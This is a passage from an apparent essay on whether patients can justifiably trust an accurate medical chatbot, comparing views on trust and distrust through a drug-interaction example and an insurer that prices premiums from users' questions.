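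Doctors can rely on an accurate program without trusting it, and evidence of its accuracy can persuade them to do so. This is a reply to people who would say that the slogan wastes good systems because doctors may ignore a program they don't trust. The slogan is harder to defend as advice to users. If it means that they should never stop questioning a system, however good the evidence for it, following it takes attention they could use on something else.

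### What this means for the patient

If the patient is using an ordinary chatbot whose makers have published nothing about its accuracy on drug interactions, then under all three approaches she should read the leaflet. On Gabriel and colleagues' account, she has no grounds for justified trust in the chatbot's competence. Healthy distrust gives her a reason for caution, and under a policy of never trusting AI she would read the leaflet whatever the makers had published.

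Now suppose independent testers have found that a chatbot gets one answer in 1,000 wrong on questions like hers, and it has nothing to gain from which medicine she takes. On Gabriel and colleagues' account, her trust in it could be justified. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* is consistent with this, because it presents distrust as a way of establishing the conditions for meaningful trust rather than as a permanent alternative to it. Only someone who took "not trusted" as a rule for users would insist that she keep questioning the answers.

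Even here, she should probably check the leaflet if it takes two minutes and the wrong combination could put her in hospital. This is because an error could do so much harm, not because trusting machines is unacceptable. If the leaflet doesn't mention the other medicine and nobody is available to ask, she has to act on the chatbot's answer or go without the pill. With evidence that good, it seems reasonable for her to take the pill and stop worrying.

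The approaches differ again if her health insurer offers the same chatbot and uses her questions to set her premium. The chatbot is as accurate as before, so she has the same grounds for believing that the two medicines are safe together. But asking may raise her premium. Gabriel and colleagues could say that the chatbot is competent but not aligned with her. Under healthy distrust, the problem is what the insurer does with the chatbot, which seems closer to the truth, since the model itself could be the same.

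She trusts the chatbot to answer correctly but distrusts the insurer's use of what she types, and she can reasonably do both at once. Her case illustrates how trust and distrust can be separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, as evidence cited by Peters and Visser suggests. You couldn't see either attitude from a single figure for how much she trusts AI.

So the main disagreement is over whether good enough evidence entitles a user to stop questioning a chatbot's answers, not over how much to trust them. It is also over whether accurate answers are enough when the company providing the chatbot has interests opposed to hers. Evidence can entitle her to stop, provided she would start again if an answer looked odd or the company changed the model. Accuracy isn't enough when the company's interests oppose hers, but distrust may not help her much either. If the insurer's chatbot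 is the only source she can reach at night, she may have to use it despite her distrust. A rule against setting premiums from patients' questions would protect her better.
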